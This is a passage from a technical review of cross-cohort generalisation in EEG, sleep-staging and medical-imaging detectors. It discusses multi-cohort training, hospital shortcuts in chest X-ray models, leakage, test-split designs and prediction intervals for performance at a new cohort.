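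Individual detectors' scores changed much more between the two tests than the average did. EventNet fell from 22% on SeizeIT1 to 14% at Filadelfia, while zhu-transformer rose from 11% to 19%, so which of the two scored higher depended on the test. SeizUnet had the largest drop, from 32% to 11%. It was the only entry trained on SeizeIT2, a later dataset from KU Leuven, which may have given it an advantage on SeizeIT1.

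## Training on several cohorts

In the SzCORE challenge, some seizure detectors trained on both the Siena and Temple recordings did worse than others trained on the Temple corpus alone. Adding a cohort doesn't guarantee a better detector, but these detectors differ in so many other ways that we can't tell what the Siena recordings contributed.

Mixing cohorts can discourage a network from learning rules that work at only one hospital. If the training data come from five hospitals, such a rule causes errors at the other four, and training pushes the network away from it. But pooling can also create a shortcut. When some hospitals have many more sick patients than others, the network can use the hospital to help predict the label.

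Pooling cohorts usually adds recordings as well as sources. Extra recordings tend to help even when they all come from one source, so a test of whether diversity helps has to hold the number of recordings constant.

### Two, three or four sleep cohorts

Olesen, Jennum and colleagues (2020) were among the first to train on several cohorts on a large scale, in *Automatic sleep stage classification with deep residual networks in a mixed-cohort setting*. They collected 15,684 PSGs from five cohorts: SHHS, MrOS, government employees in Wisconsin, patients of Stanford's sleep clinic, and a small set from a hospital in Coimbra. They held out about a tenth of the people in each cohort for testing.

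In their main experiment on diversity, they trained the same network on 500 recordings from each possible combination of two, three or four cohorts. The last two columns below separate the combinations with SHHS from those without it.

| Cohorts in training | Average accuracy | Average with SHHS | Average without SHHS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.788 | 0.819 | 0.767 |
| Three | 0.808 | 0.821 | 0.790 |
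| Four | 0.821 | 0.828 | 0.794 |

The choice of test patients, but not the number of recordings, explains part of the rise from 0.788 to 0.821. Olesen and colleagues tested every network on the same 1,584 recordings from all five cohorts, so adding a cohort to the training data turned its test recordings from external to internal. SHHS matters most because it supplied 53% of the test recordings. It was in four of the ten pairs of training cohorts, six of the ten sets of three and four of the five sets of four. If it had been in 40% of the combinations of each size, the rise would have been about 0.020 instead of 0.033.

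The paper is also inconsistent about whether the improvement from more sources is significant. Its discussion calls the improvement non-significant, but its closing summary says that more sources "significantly improve" performance.

Another experiment shows how much the match between training and test data matters. Olesen and colleagues trained a network on 1% of the available training data, about 137 recordings, with the five cohorts in roughly the same proportions as in the test set. It reached an accuracy of 0.824, slightly above the average from training on 500 recordings from four cohorts. Training on all of the roughly 13,700 recordings raised the accuracy only to 0.869.

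Networks transferred much better between some cohorts than between others. The network trained on SHHS scored 0.872 on other SHHS patients but 0.721 on Stanford patients. The one trained on Stanford patients scored 0.824 on the Wisconsin cohort and 0.704 on the Coimbra cohort.

A network trained on the four other cohorts, with more than 11,000 recordings, scored 0.826 on the Wisconsin cohort, hardly better than the network trained on fewer than 700 recordings from Stanford. A network trained on other people from Wisconsin scored 0.865. One well-matched cohort can thus work as well as a large mixture, but, as with the local networks of Alvarez-Estevez and Rijsman, a hospital without labels cannot know which cohort to choose.

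### SLEEPYLAND

SLEEPYLAND, the sleep-staging framework by Dei Rossi and colleagues, uses a much larger training mixture, with about 27,500 recordings from 17 datasets in the National Sleep Research Resource. The team trained three network designs separately on EEG, EOG and both, and averaged the models' probabilities to form an ensemble called SOMNUS. They tested it on seven datasets that supplied no training data.

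The ensemble's macro F1 averaged 77.5% on held-back patients from the 17 training datasets and 76.2% on the seven unseen datasets. The unseen datasets may be easier to score, so this gap of about one point may understate how much performance drops on new data. Comparing scores on the same dataset is more informative. Dei Rossi and colleagues list the published results of U-Sleep, whose training data included four of the seven datasets.

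| Dataset | U-Sleep, with this dataset in training | SOMNUS, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Danish Centre for Sleep Medicine | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| PhysioNet 2018 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Sleep-EDF, healthy adults | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Sleep-EDF, temazepam study | 0.76 | 0.78 |

SOMNUS did about as well or slightly better on two datasets and 0.04 to 0.06 worse on the other two. An ensemble normally has an advantage over a single network, so local training data probably help more than these figures suggest.

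Dei Rossi and colleagues also trained an EEG-only model on SHHS alone. It matched its counterpart trained on 17 datasets only when tested on SHHS, and it failed badly on some other datasets. The counterpart also had more than three times as many recordings. SHHS is already so large that this difference in quantity seems unlikely to explain the worst failures, but the experiment can't rule it out.

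For the other comparison, the team retrained the ensemble without the datasets added to the repository after 2022, leaving nine datasets and about 18,100 recordings. The full pool gave better results on five of the seven unseen datasets and on the newer training datasets, which only it included. It did slightly worse on the nine datasets that both pools shared. Dei Rossi and colleagues suggest that the networks fitted these datasets less closely because they made up a smaller share of the full pool. A hospital that contributes recordings to a shared pool may therefore get a model that does slightly worse on its own patients, even if it works better elsewhere.

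Training on pooled cohorts also left differences in performance between patients. The team tested 6,633 recordings from Bern's sleep registry that they had not used in training, and modelled how the errors depended on age, sex, the apnoea-hypopnoea index and the number of leg movements per hour. Macro F1 fell as breathing disturbances and leg movements increased, and it was lower in children and the elderly than in middle-aged patients. It was also about one point lower in men than in women after adjustment for the other factors. Combining the networks raised the overall score, but these differences remained.

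To explain the lower scores on children's recordings, Dei Rossi and colleagues point to the different scoring rules for children and to changes in the EEG with age. Lack of data does not explain the gap, since the training pool included about 5,600 recordings from two mostly paediatric datasets.

Errors can also cancel out in a nightly total. For a 50-year-old woman with no breathing disturbances or leg movements, the model predicted total sleep time only nine minutes too short, but SOMNUS underestimated N1 by about 28 minutes, overestimated N2 by 37 and underestimated N3 by 23. The paper's text describes N1 as overestimated, but its table shows an underestimate, and only an underestimate makes the stage errors add up to the error in total sleep. The Bern scorers may also mark N1 more readily than the American scorers whose labels the networks learned from.

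### One source or five in pretraining

Foundation models make the same question easier to study because their pretraining needs no labels, which avoids differences between scorers. In *OSF* (Open Sleep Foundation Model), Shuai, Xu and colleagues (2026) pretrained a sleep model on five American datasets and compared it with the same design pretrained on SHHS alone. During pretraining, the network receives two versions of the same 30 seconds of recording with different parts blanked out, and learns to produce matching outputs for both.

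The researchers then froze the network and trained a simple classifier on its outputs. They used MrOS as the unseen cohort but excluded it only from pretraining. The classifier learned from labelled MrOS recordings, so the experiment measures how useful the features are at a hospital that already has labels.

Shuai and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1%, 10% and 100% of each training set, and the model trained on five datasets did better on MrOS every time. However, the same percentage gave that model more data, because the five datasets together supplied 10.8 million scoring epochs for training, 1.82 times the 5.9 million from SHHS.

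We can estimate how much of the advantage comes from the extra data. Suppose the SHHS-only model improves by the same amount each time its training data double. Increasing the data 1.82 times should then give log(1.82) / log(10) = 26% of the measured gain from a tenfold increase. For arousals, going from 10% to 100% of SHHS raised the AUC from 0.847 to 0.921, a gain of 0.074. Matching the size of the pool would therefore raise the AUC from 0.847 by 0.26 × 0.074 = 0.019, to 0.866. The table applies this calculation to three tasks.

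| Task on MrOS | Share of data | SHHS only | SHHS only, estimated at the pool's size | Five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep stages | 1% | 0.889 | 0.904 | 0.905 |
| Sleep stages | 10% | 0.948 | 0.954 | 0.961 |
| Arousals | 1% | 0.754 | 0.778 | 0.776 |
| Arousals | 10% | 0.847 | 0.866 | 0.884 |
| Hypopnoeas | 1% | 0.635 | 0.655 | 0.668 |
| Hypopnoeas | 10% | 0.713 | 0.725 | 0.739 |

By this rough estimate, the extra data account for about two-thirds of the advantage and the variety of sources for perhaps a third. With all the data, the advantage shrank to 0.003 for sleep stages, 0.007 for arousals and 0.018 for hypopnoeas. On SHHS itself, the SHHS-only model then performed equally well on sleep stages and very slightly better on arousals and hypopnoeas.

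Changing the training method had a far larger effect than adding sources. Blanking out half of the channels at random, in addition to stretches of time, raised the AUC on MrOS from 0.822 to 0.928 for arousals and from 0.727 to 0.777 for hypopnoeas. AnySleep's random channel subsets use the same idea, but OSF expects a fixed set of 12 channels and fills missing ones with zeros.

The team also removed groups of channels at test time to imitate simpler recordings.

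| Channels available | Arousals on MrOS | Hypopnoeas on MrOS |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 0.928 | 0.777 |
| EEG and EOG only | 0.922 | 0.688 |
| Breathing signals only | 0.866 | 0.810 |

Without the breathing signals, the model detected hypopnoeas less well, as expected. More surprisingly, it detected them better from the breathing signals alone than from all 12 channels. Irrelevant channels can evidently make a simple classifier perform worse.

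Shuai and colleagues also corrupted channels other than the EEG and EOG instead of removing them. When sensors came loose for part of the recording, the AUC for hypopnoeas hardly changed, at 0.762. When the channels contained random noise, it fell to 0.694, below the 0.731 of SleepFM, an earlier foundation model. Training with missing channels therefore seems to prepare a network for lost signals, but much less for noisy ones.

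Of the sleep experiments so far, only the 500-recording experiment by Olesen and colleagues varied the number of cohorts while keeping the amount of training data constant, and its test set included patients from the training cohorts. The SLEEPYLAND and OSF comparisons have better test cohorts but change the number of cohorts and the amount of data together. A cleaner experiment would train networks on the same total number of recordings, drawn from one, two, four or eight cohorts, and test them all on a cohort excluded from every training set.

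### When a second hospital makes a model worse

Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *When More is Less* that adding training data can make a model worse, even when the new data come from a hospital where it will be tested. They used four public collections of chest X-rays and nine labels: seven for specific findings, one for any of them and one for no finding. For each label, they trained one network on data from a single hospital and another on data from that hospital and a second, then tested both networks at both hospitals. Four starting hospitals, three possible additions and nine labels give 108 settings.

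They measured worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among four groups of test patients (sick and healthy at each hospital). A model that misses nearly every sick patient at one hospital therefore scores poorly, even if it is excellent for the other three groups.

Adding the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 settings (43%), even though the two-hospital networks had more training images, which should have helped them. When the team cut the combined training set to the size of the single hospital's, adding the second hospital did harm about as often as it helped, lowering worst-group accuracy in 51% of settings. Few other experiments separate the effect of a second source from the effect of extra data.

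Compton and colleagues attribute the damage to shortcut learning, because the hospitals had very different rates of the same finding.

| Finding | MIMIC | CheXpert | NIH | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 6.8% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 4.8% |
| Enlarged heart | 17.1% | 12.4% | 2.5% | 9.2% |
| Oedema | 11.8% | 26.0% | 2.1% | 1.2% |
| Pneumothorax | 4.2% | 9.3% | 4.7% | 0.3% |

Take oedema at CheXpert and PadChest. For an ideal network that knows the hospital, the odds that a patient has oedema are

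odds after seeing the image = odds at that hospital × strength of the evidence

where the strength of the evidence is how many times more common such an image is among patients with oedema than among those without. The odds before seeing the image are 0.26 / 0.74 = 0.35 at CheXpert and 0.0123 / 0.9877 = 0.0125 at PadChest. To call an image oedema, the network needs the final odds to exceed 1. This takes evidence of strength 2.8 at CheXpert but 80 at PadChest.

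A network trained only on CheXpert would apply its lenient standard of 2.8 to patients from both hospitals. Adding PadChest's images to the training data makes it require much stronger evidence to detect oedema in PadChest's patients. It then makes fewer mistakes overall, because nearly all of those patients are free of oedema, but it misses more of the few who have it, and they become the group on which it performs worst.

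Two results fit this account. For most findings, worst-group accuracy fell when the added hospital had a lower rate of the finding than the original one. In 37 of the 47 harmful settings, accuracy rose in the groups where guessing from the hospital would be right and fell in the groups where it would be wrong.

Pneumonia was also harder to recognise than an enlarged heart, with a typical worst-group accuracy of 0.16 compared with 0.36. Adding training data from a second hospital nearly always helped with an enlarged heart but often hurt with pneumonia, although the rates of both varied a lot between hospitals. Compton and colleagues suggest that a network relies more on the hospital when the signs of disease are hard to find. The hospital is usually easy to identify, and a network picked the right one of the four 73% of the time from a patch of 8 by 8 pixels at the centre of the image.

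As a remedy, the team balanced the hospitals by discarding images without the finding from the hospital where it was less common, until the finding was equally common in both. Balancing improved on the unbalanced mixture in 45 of the 47 settings where adding a second hospital had hurt performance, and in 33 of those it also beat training on one hospital. Across all 108 settings, the share in which training on two hospitals did worse than training on one fell from 43% to about 20%.

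Balancing helped most when the rates had been far apart, but this is also when it discards the most data. To raise PadChest's oedema rate from 1.2% to CheXpert's 26%, a researcher has to keep all 1,230 images with oedema and only about 3,500 of the nearly 99,000 without it. Balancing made the result worse in 26 of the 61 settings where the second hospital had already helped, probably because it threw away useful images. Giving the rare cases more weight in training would avoid discarding images, but Compton and colleagues did not test this.

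Equal disease rates do not always remove the shortcut either. Balancing makes hospital and disease unrelated across the whole training set, but they can still be related among images that look alike. Suppose a faint haze can come either from pneumonia or from one hospital's scanner. Even if all hospitals have the same pneumonia rate, a hazy image from that hospital is less likely to show pneumonia than one from elsewhere, so a network can still predict better by recognising the hospital.

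Compton and colleagues measured something different from Zech and colleagues, who found that a network trained on two hospitals did best at a third, so the results do not necessarily conflict. Zech and colleagues used AUC, which depends only on how the network ranks the images. Much of the damage in the oedema example comes from one hospital's stricter standard, which does not change the ranking of that hospital's own images. A lower threshold there could repair this damage if the hospital has enough labelled patients to choose one. Compton and colleagues also tested only at the two training hospitals, so they did not measure whether adding the second helped at a third.

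This shortcut helps a network much less in sleep staging. According to Olesen and colleagues, deep sleep makes up 17.5% of sleep in SHHS and 7.2% in the Wisconsin cohort. The odds of deep sleep differ by a factor of 2.7, compared with 28 for oedema between CheXpert and PadChest. The odds that a given second contains an arousal differ by a factor of about 1.7 between MESA and the Icelandic recordings. Nearly every sleeper also supplies examples of every stage, whereas most X-ray patients lack any given finding. These differences may explain why mixing cohorts has worked better for sleep staging than for X-rays. They also suggest that pooling is riskiest for diagnoses, particularly when some sites contribute only patients or only controls, as in the depression data of Wong and colleagues.

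### Do large pretrained models solve the problem?

EEG foundation models are trained on far more sources than most detectors, so they might work better on a new cohort. In September 2026, *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* introduced EEG-Arena, the largest comparison so far. EEG-Arena covers 30 pretrained models and 25 conventional ones on 57 tasks from 23 datasets. EEG-Bench, from the year before, covered three pretrained models and 11 tasks.

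The pretrained models beat strong specialist networks on most of the tasks, whereas Liu and colleagues found specialists competitive on many tasks. To isolate the effect of pretraining, the EEG-Arena team also trained the same architectures from scratch. Pretraining helped, and it helped more consistently when the new task had more labelled examples, so it does more than compensate for a shortage of labels.

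Larger models did not consistently do better, but more pretraining data helped when the architecture stayed the same. Bigger collections usually contain more sources too, so this result doesn't show whether the amount of data or its diversity helped. The team excluded a model's results from the overall comparisons if its pretraining data overlapped with the test dataset. This was sensible, because a cohort that looks external may be in the pretraining data of a model trained on dozens of public collections.

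EEG-Arena's standard splits divide the data by person rather than by hospital, so its scores measure how well a model adapts to a dataset when labels are available. A detector that a hospital installs without further training has a harder task.

*On Sleep-Wake Disorder Identification from Polysomnographic Representations* (Dei Rossi, Fiorillo and colleagues, October 2026) compared three foundation models trained without labels with networks trained for ordinary sleep staging. The task was to identify six groups of disorders, including insomnia, disordered breathing and abnormal sleepiness, from 7,906 overnight recordings in the Bern registry, which had not been used to pretrain any of the models. The team kept all the networks frozen and trained the same kind of classifier on the outputs of each. The table gives the AUC averaged over the six groups.

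| Model | Pretraining | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| SleepTransformer, EEG | Sleep stages, one cohort | 0.704 |
| SleepTransformer, EEG | Sleep stages, several cohorts | 0.716 |
| SleepTransformer, EEG, EOG, EMG and heart signal | Sleep stages, several cohorts | 0.724 |
| SleepTransformer, the same plus breathing effort | Sleep stages, several cohorts | 0.743 |
| SleepFM | No labels, several cohorts | 0.722 |
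| OSF | No labels, several cohorts | 0.726 |
| Hypnos | No labels, several cohorts | 0.728 |

All three foundation models look better than the EEG-only model trained on a single cohort, but slightly worse than a staging network trained on similar data and signals. A developer who compares a new foundation model only with a small single-cohort network could therefore mistake a gain from the data for a gain from the pretraining method.

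For this task, having the right signals mattered more than having more cohorts or more hours of data. Training on several cohorts instead of one raised the AUC by 0.012, and using the full set of signals instead of only EEG raised it by another 0.027. Disordered breathing gained the most from the added signals, with its AUC rising from 0.826 to 0.874 once the network had breathing signals. SleepFM was trained on about twice as much data as the other two foundation models but scored the lowest.

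The best models differ only slightly in performance, and the team that built SLEEPYLAND also ran this comparison. Sleep disorders are closely related to sleep stages, which favours networks trained on staging. The labels are diagnoses of whole nights, so the results give little evidence of how well the models would find individual arousals or seizures. The networks were pretrained without data from Bern, but the classifiers were trained on Bern's own diagnoses, just as OSF's classifier was trained on labels from MrOS.

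In practice, a new hospital then has to know how many labels it needs. Shuai and colleagues tested this on MrOS by training the classifier on a few labelled epochs of each class. For staging, they merged N1 and N2, which left four classes.

| Labelled epochs per class | Sleep stages | Arousals | Hypopnoeas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.759 | 0.614 | 0.554 |
| 5 | 0.892 | 0.679 | 0.559 |
| 50 | 0.945 | 0.839 | 0.629 |
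| All of the training labels | 0.973 | 0.928 | 0.777 |

For sleep stages, 50 labelled epochs per class, or 100 minutes of recording in total, were enough to bring the AUC within 0.03 of the AUC with all the labels. A hospital could label that many in a morning, though it would have to search through more of the recordings to find 50 epochs of the rarer stages. Detecting arousals and hypopnoeas took far more labels. With 50 epochs containing hypopnoeas and 50 without, the classifier was only modestly better than guessing, and the full result took about three million labelled epochs from roughly 3,100 nights.

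## Designing a test across cohorts

Anyone designing a test has to decide what the detector may see of a cohort beforehand, because the answer determines what the score means.

| Design | What is new to the detector | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Split by stretch of recording | Only the moments tested | Accuracy on people it already knows |
| Split by patient | The patients | Accuracy on further patients from the same cohorts |
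| Leave out one cohort at a time | The patients and their cohort | How well this way of training works for a new cohort |
| Reserve whole cohorts | The patients and their cohort | How well the finished detector works on those cohorts |

### Ways of splitting the data

Lu and colleagues use the first two designs in OmniEEG-Bench. In one version they split each person's samples 8:1:1 into training, validation (for choosing settings) and test sets, and in the other they split the people in the same ratio. The first would suit a headset that its owner calibrates before use. Only the second is relevant for a detector meant for new patients.

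Testing a detector on held-out patients from the dataset it was trained on is an internal test, even if a researcher repeats it on several datasets. Wang and colleagues call their evaluation of LGFNet "cross-dataset", but they trained and tested the network separately within each of five datasets.

Pooling many hospitals and splitting by patient doesn't make the test external either. *Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models* (2026) shows why with a regression model that includes an adjustment for each hospital. For the internal test, the researchers spread 813 hospital stays over ten groups so that every hospital always contributed to training. The model could therefore use each hospital's adjustment when it predicted the held-back stays. For 626 stays in 20 other hospitals, it had no such adjustments and used only the part of the model shared by all hospitals.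 A neural network that recognises the hospital can make similar adjustments without anyone building them in, and it also loses them at a new hospital.

Leaving out one cohort at a time removes this advantage. The researcher trains on all cohorts but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats until every cohort has been the test set. Clinical statisticians call this internal-external cross-validation, and Guillot and Thorey used it for RobustSleepNet.

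Researchers have to make every choice, including the model's settings, within the training cohorts. *Evaluating Conformal Reliability of Pathway-Level Transcriptomic Signatures Under Cross-Cohort Shift* (2026), a study of deaths from sepsis, did this with two nested loops. The outer loop set aside each of four cohorts in turn. The inner loop left out each of the other three in turn to compare 11 strengths of a penalty that keeps a model simple. This requires 4 × 3 × 11 = 132 fits before the final four. That many fits take little computation for logistic regression but a great deal for a large neural network.

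The same rule applies to preparing the data. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues, 2026) left out one of five Dutch hospitals at a time and filled in missing values with a model fitted only to training patients from the other four.

This design tests a different model each time a cohort is left out, so the detector that a hospital would install, trained on all the cohorts, never gets an external test. Leaving out a large cohort also shrinks the training set. *Dual Model Deep Learning for Alzheimer Prognostication* (2025) left out each of eight research centres in turn. The largest centre had 794 of the 1,945 participants and the lowest score of the eight on the study's main measure. Its participants may have been harder to predict, or the model may have performed worse because it was trained without 41% of the data.

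Reserving whole cohorts allows a test of the finished detector, but the result depends heavily on which cohorts are reserved. *Trajectory-guided discharge stratification for heart failure* (2025) trained on four hospitals in one region and reserved two, which the researchers chose to represent a small and a medium-sized hospital. They argue that public datasets differ too much from their own patients, treatments and record systems to be a relevant test. That is reasonable for a model that will be used only in that region, but results from two neighbouring hospitals give little evidence of how it would perform elsewhere.

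A developer can combine the two designs by leaving out one cohort at a time during development and keeping several others for a single test at the end.

### Leakage

Leakage means that information about the test data reaches the detector, or its developers, before the test. In the simplest case, the same patient has recordings in both the training and test sets. SHHS has 8,444 recordings from 5,797 people, so nearly 2,650 people have two recordings each, which make up about 63% of the total. If a researcher assigned 80% of the recordings to training at random, about 0.63 × 0.8 = 50% of the test recordings would come from someone in the training set. Some cohorts have more recordings per person. The ABC study of sleep apnoea and weight-loss surgery has 132 recordings from 49 patients, according to Dei Rossi and colleagues.

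The same patient can also appear in two cohorts, particularly when hospitals are close together. *Trajectory-guided discharge stratification for heart failure* assigned each patient to the hospital that first diagnosed their heart failure, so no patient counted towards two hospitals.

A pretrained model may have seen the test cohort during pretraining, so EEG-Arena excluded such results. This overlap can also distort conclusions about why some models perform better. Lu and colleagues found that models pretrained on more datasets tended to rank higher on their benchmark, which they attribute to the variety of the data. But a larger collection is also more likely to contain the test recordings, and four of the benchmark's 58 tasks use the Temple archive, a common source of pretraining data.

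Their statistical evidence for the trend is also weaker than it looks. They calculated a correlation for each dataset and tested whether the correlations differed from zero, which gave a p-value of about one in ten million. This test treats the datasets as independent evidence, although all the correlations compare the same ten models.

Developers can also overfit to a test set that no model has trained on, by using it many times. Suppose a team tests many equally good versions of a network, and each score has an independent, normally distributed chance error with a standard deviation of about one point. The best of ten versions will then score about 1.5 points above the true level, and the best of 100 about 2.5 points above it.

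Repeated testing on the same recordings can mislead a whole field. Wang and colleagues compare LGFNet with 13 earlier results on a 20-person version of Sleep-EDF. LGFNet's accuracy is 1.9 points above the best of them. This may be a real improvement, but after so many attempts on the same 20 people, a lead of that size needs confirming on other recordings.

Private test data, like those that Dan and colleagues used in the SzCORE challenge, make it harder to tune a detector to the test set. Dan and colleagues also invite other laboratories to contribute private test datasets to the SzCORE platform. However, a team learns something about the test set from every score it receives, so this protection weakens with each submission. Limiting the number of submissions slows this down.

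### Why the cohort is the unit

SOMNUS, the ensemble from SLEEPYLAND, is a good case for estimating how a detector might perform at a new site, because Dei Rossi and colleagues tested it on seven datasets not used in training. The standard error in the last column is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of recordings. It measures how precisely the test estimates the average for patients like those in that dataset.

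| Dataset | Recordings | Mean macro F1 | Standard deviation between recordings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bern registry | 8,410 | 71.6 | 11.2 | 0.1 |
| Danish Centre for Sleep Medicine | 255 | 80.3 | 8.3 | 0.5 |
| Dreem, healthy | 25 | 83.6 | 6.6 | 1.3 |
| Dreem, apnoea | 55 | 79.2 | 7.9 | 1.1 |
| PhysioNet 2018 | 994 | 69.4 | 9.7 | 0.3 |
| Sleep-EDF, healthy | 153 | 74.0 | 8.1 | 0.7 |
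| Sleep-EDF, temazepam study | 44 | 75.6 | 7.6 | 1.1 |

Pooling all 9,936 recordings gives an average of 71.7, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 points either way. Bern supplies 85% of the recordings, so the average mostly reflects the results there. The interval would be a very poor forecast for a new clinic, since six of the seven datasets fall outside it.

Recordings from one cohort share equipment, scorers and recruitment methods. Whatever makes Bern difficult for SOMNUS affects thousands of Bern recordings, so adding more of them does not average it out. For a question about new clinics, the table therefore contains seven observations, one per cohort. For the same reason, *Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models* gives its 20 external hospitals equal weight, regardless of size.

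### A prediction interval for a new cohort

Statisticians describe such data with a random-effects model. If y_j is the average score on cohort j, then

y_j = μ + u_j + e_j

Here μ is the average over all cohorts of this kind, and u_j is the amount by which cohort j's true average differs from μ. We assume that the u_j come from a normal distribution with standard deviation τ. The error e_j arises because the test used a limited number of recordings. More recordings shrink e_j but leave u_j unchanged.

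The seven scores in the table have a mean of 76.2 and a standard deviation S of 5.05, so their variance is 25.5. Subtracting the average squared standard error of 0.7 leaves a variance of 24.8 between cohorts, which gives an estimate of 5.0 for τ. Differences between cohorts therefore account for about 97% of the variance in these scores.

For k cohorts with equal weight, the 95% prediction interval for the score on one more cohort is

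mean ± t × S × √(1 + 1/k)

The 1 under the root stands for the new cohort's own deviation, and 1/k for the uncertainty about μ. The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. It is larger than the usual 1.96 because S is itself only an estimate. With seven cohorts, t is 2.45:

76.2 ± 2.45 × 5.05 × √(1 + 1/7) = 76.2 ± 13.2

The interval runs from about 63 to 89, while the 95% confidence interval for μ runs from 71.6 to 80.9. If a paper reports only the second interval, readers learn how precisely the average across cohorts was estimated, but a clinic needs to know what to expect in its own cohort.

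Testing on more cohorts narrows the interval, quickly at first. The table assumes that the standard deviation stays at 5.05.

| Cohorts tested | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|
| 3 | Mean ± 25.1 |
| 5 | Mean ± 15.4 |
| 7 | Mean ± 13.2 |
| 20 | Mean ± 10.8 |
| 50 | Mean ± 10.3 |

With three cohorts, the interval is almost useless. Adding cohorts beyond about 20 barely narrows it, because most of the remaining width comes from real differences between cohorts. To narrow it further, developers would have to make the detector more consistent or find out which features of a cohort predict a low score.

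### Why the interval is probably too optimistic

The calculation assumes that the seven cohorts are independent, but they aren't. The same scorers labelled both Dreem datasets, and both Sleep-EDF datasets come from one collection with the same two EEG derivations. If we average each pair and treat it as a single cohort, five scores remain, with a mean of 75.5 and a standard deviation of 5.3. The interval widens to between 59.5 and 91.5.

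It also assumes that the new clinic comes from the same population of cohorts as the seven. Those seven are datasets that someone had recorded, labelled and agreed to share, rather than a random sample, and all come from Europe or the United States. Results from hospitals with different equipment or mostly paediatric patients could fall outside the interval more than one time in 20.

Normality is doubtful too, since macro F1 cannot exceed 100. Even among the 17 datasets that supplied its training data, SOMNUS never averaged more than 87.2, so an upper limit of 89 for an unseen cohort looks too high. The same calculation on the log-odds of each score, which has no upper limit, gives a range of 61 to 87. Seven cohorts also give only a rough estimate of the spread. Even if every assumption held, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 3.3 to 11.1.

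The range of 63 to 89 is a rough guide, and I would trust its width more than its exact limits. It applies to the average over a cohort's recordings. Individual patients vary far more, with a standard deviation of 11.2 points at Bern alone.

A model may need a separate interval for each of its outputs. *Dual Model Deep Learning for Alzheimer Prognostication* predicts how soon a person will decline and the course of that decline. It evaluates the predictions of how soon with the C-index, the share of comparable pairs of people whom the model puts in the right order. It evaluates the predicted starting point of the course with R², the share of the variation between people that the model explains. The intervals below use the formula above.

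| Output | Mean over eight centres | Range | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to decline (C-index) | 0.938 | 0.904 to 0.968 | 0.88 to 1.00 |
| Starting point of the course (R²) | 0.317 | 0.034 to 0.620 | −0.16 to 0.79 |

The first output should work at most similar centres, but the second might do no better at the next one than predicting the average for everyone (an R² of zero). Centre size did not explain the differences. These intervals are rougher than the one for SOMNUS because each score comes from a different model, and any two models share six of their seven training centres.

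### Changing one thing at a time

To find out why a detector failed at a particular hospital, a researcher can change one feature of the data and keep everything else the same. A wide interval does not identify the cause.

Suppose a detector trained on MrOS does worse on recordings from the Danish Centre for Sleep Medicine, which keep less of the slowest activity. The researcher can filter held-out MrOS recordings to the same frequency band as the Danish ones and run the detector again. The patients, electrodes and labels stay the same, so any change in the score comes from the filter. The test works only in this direction, because no filter can restore the slow activity missing from the Danish recordings.

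Researchers can also imitate a difference in the number of channels. The Danish files have eight EEG derivations, while MrOS has two. If the detector combines all available channels, the researcher can drop the six extra ones from the Danish recordings and see whether the score recovers. Some equipment can't be imitated well enough, and it would then be better to record the same sleepers with both systems at once.

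Testing the labels requires scorers from both centres to score the same nights, preferably some from each cohort. If the detector agrees better with scorers from the centre that labelled its training data on every set of nights, it has probably learned that centre's scoring habits. The choice of scorers can matter a lot, as it did for the arousal detector in Iceland.

Sometimes two sites already share a feature that usually differs. *Patient-Level, Leakage-Aware Deep Learning for Cross-Center Periapical Radiograph Classification* (2026) used dental X-rays from two clinics with identical hardware. The researchers trained a network at each clinic and tested it on all of the other clinic's patients, three times in each direction. They attribute any drop in performance to the patients because the machines were the same, but differences in how staff position patients or label the images could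 also cause one.

The combined effect of several changes may differ from the sum of their separate effects. Alvarez-Estevez and Rijsman would have missed that their filters worsened the Dublin results if they had tested the filters only on other databases. When researchers suspect that two features interact, they need to test the detector with both features, with each one alone, and with neither.

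### Matching patients across sites

Researchers can't change a patient's age or illness, but they can weight some patients' data more heavily. For example, children might make up 20% of patients at the training hospital and half at the new one.

| | Adults | Children | Average with each hospital's own mix | Average with 20% children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
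| New hospital | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The score falls by 0.07 at the new hospital. Weighting its patients to match the training hospital's age mix recovers 0.03, so that part of the drop comes from the new hospital's larger share of children. The remaining 0.04 has some other cause.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues did this with many characteristics at once. They predicted deaths within 30 days of catheter-based heart valve replacement in 10,693 patients from five hospitals. They scored the predictions with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1), so a lower score is better.

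Four of the five hospitals showed a gap between internal and external results. After matching, the gap shrank or vanished for three of them, which suggests that differences between patients had caused most of it. A larger gap remained at Hospital 5. Its death rate was the lowest of the five, which should normally lower the Brier score, so a difference in death rates is unlikely to explain the gap. But only about 45 of its 1,672 patients (2.7%) died, and a few more or fewer deaths could change the result noticeably.

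The team also measured how much each external patient resembled the training patients. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses data and then reconstructs it, on data from patients at the other hospitals. If it reconstructs a patient's data badly, that patient is unlike those it was trained on. At all five hospitals, errors in predicting death were higher for patients who were less like the training patients. At Hospital 4, errors rose gradually as similarity fell, then jumped in the least similar tenth of patients.

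How to handle patients like those in the last tenth depends on where the model will be used. At the four training hospitals, such patients will be rare, and software could withhold predictions for them. At Hospital 4, they make up a substantial share of patients, so Azizmalayeri and colleagues would prefer to adapt the model for them.

Matching needs enough similar patients at both sites, which would be hard to find for MESA and the much younger Icelandic volunteers. It also corrects only for recorded characteristics. Matching patients by age and breathing disturbances, for example, would not remove any difference between the hospitals' scorers.

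### Harmonised or original recordings

Most tests across cohorts use harmonised recordings, in which researchers have already standardised channel names, sampling rates and label formats. This is sensible for testing whether a detector recognises sleep stages or seizures in new patients. A clinic that wants to install the detector also needs to know whether it works on files from its own equipment.

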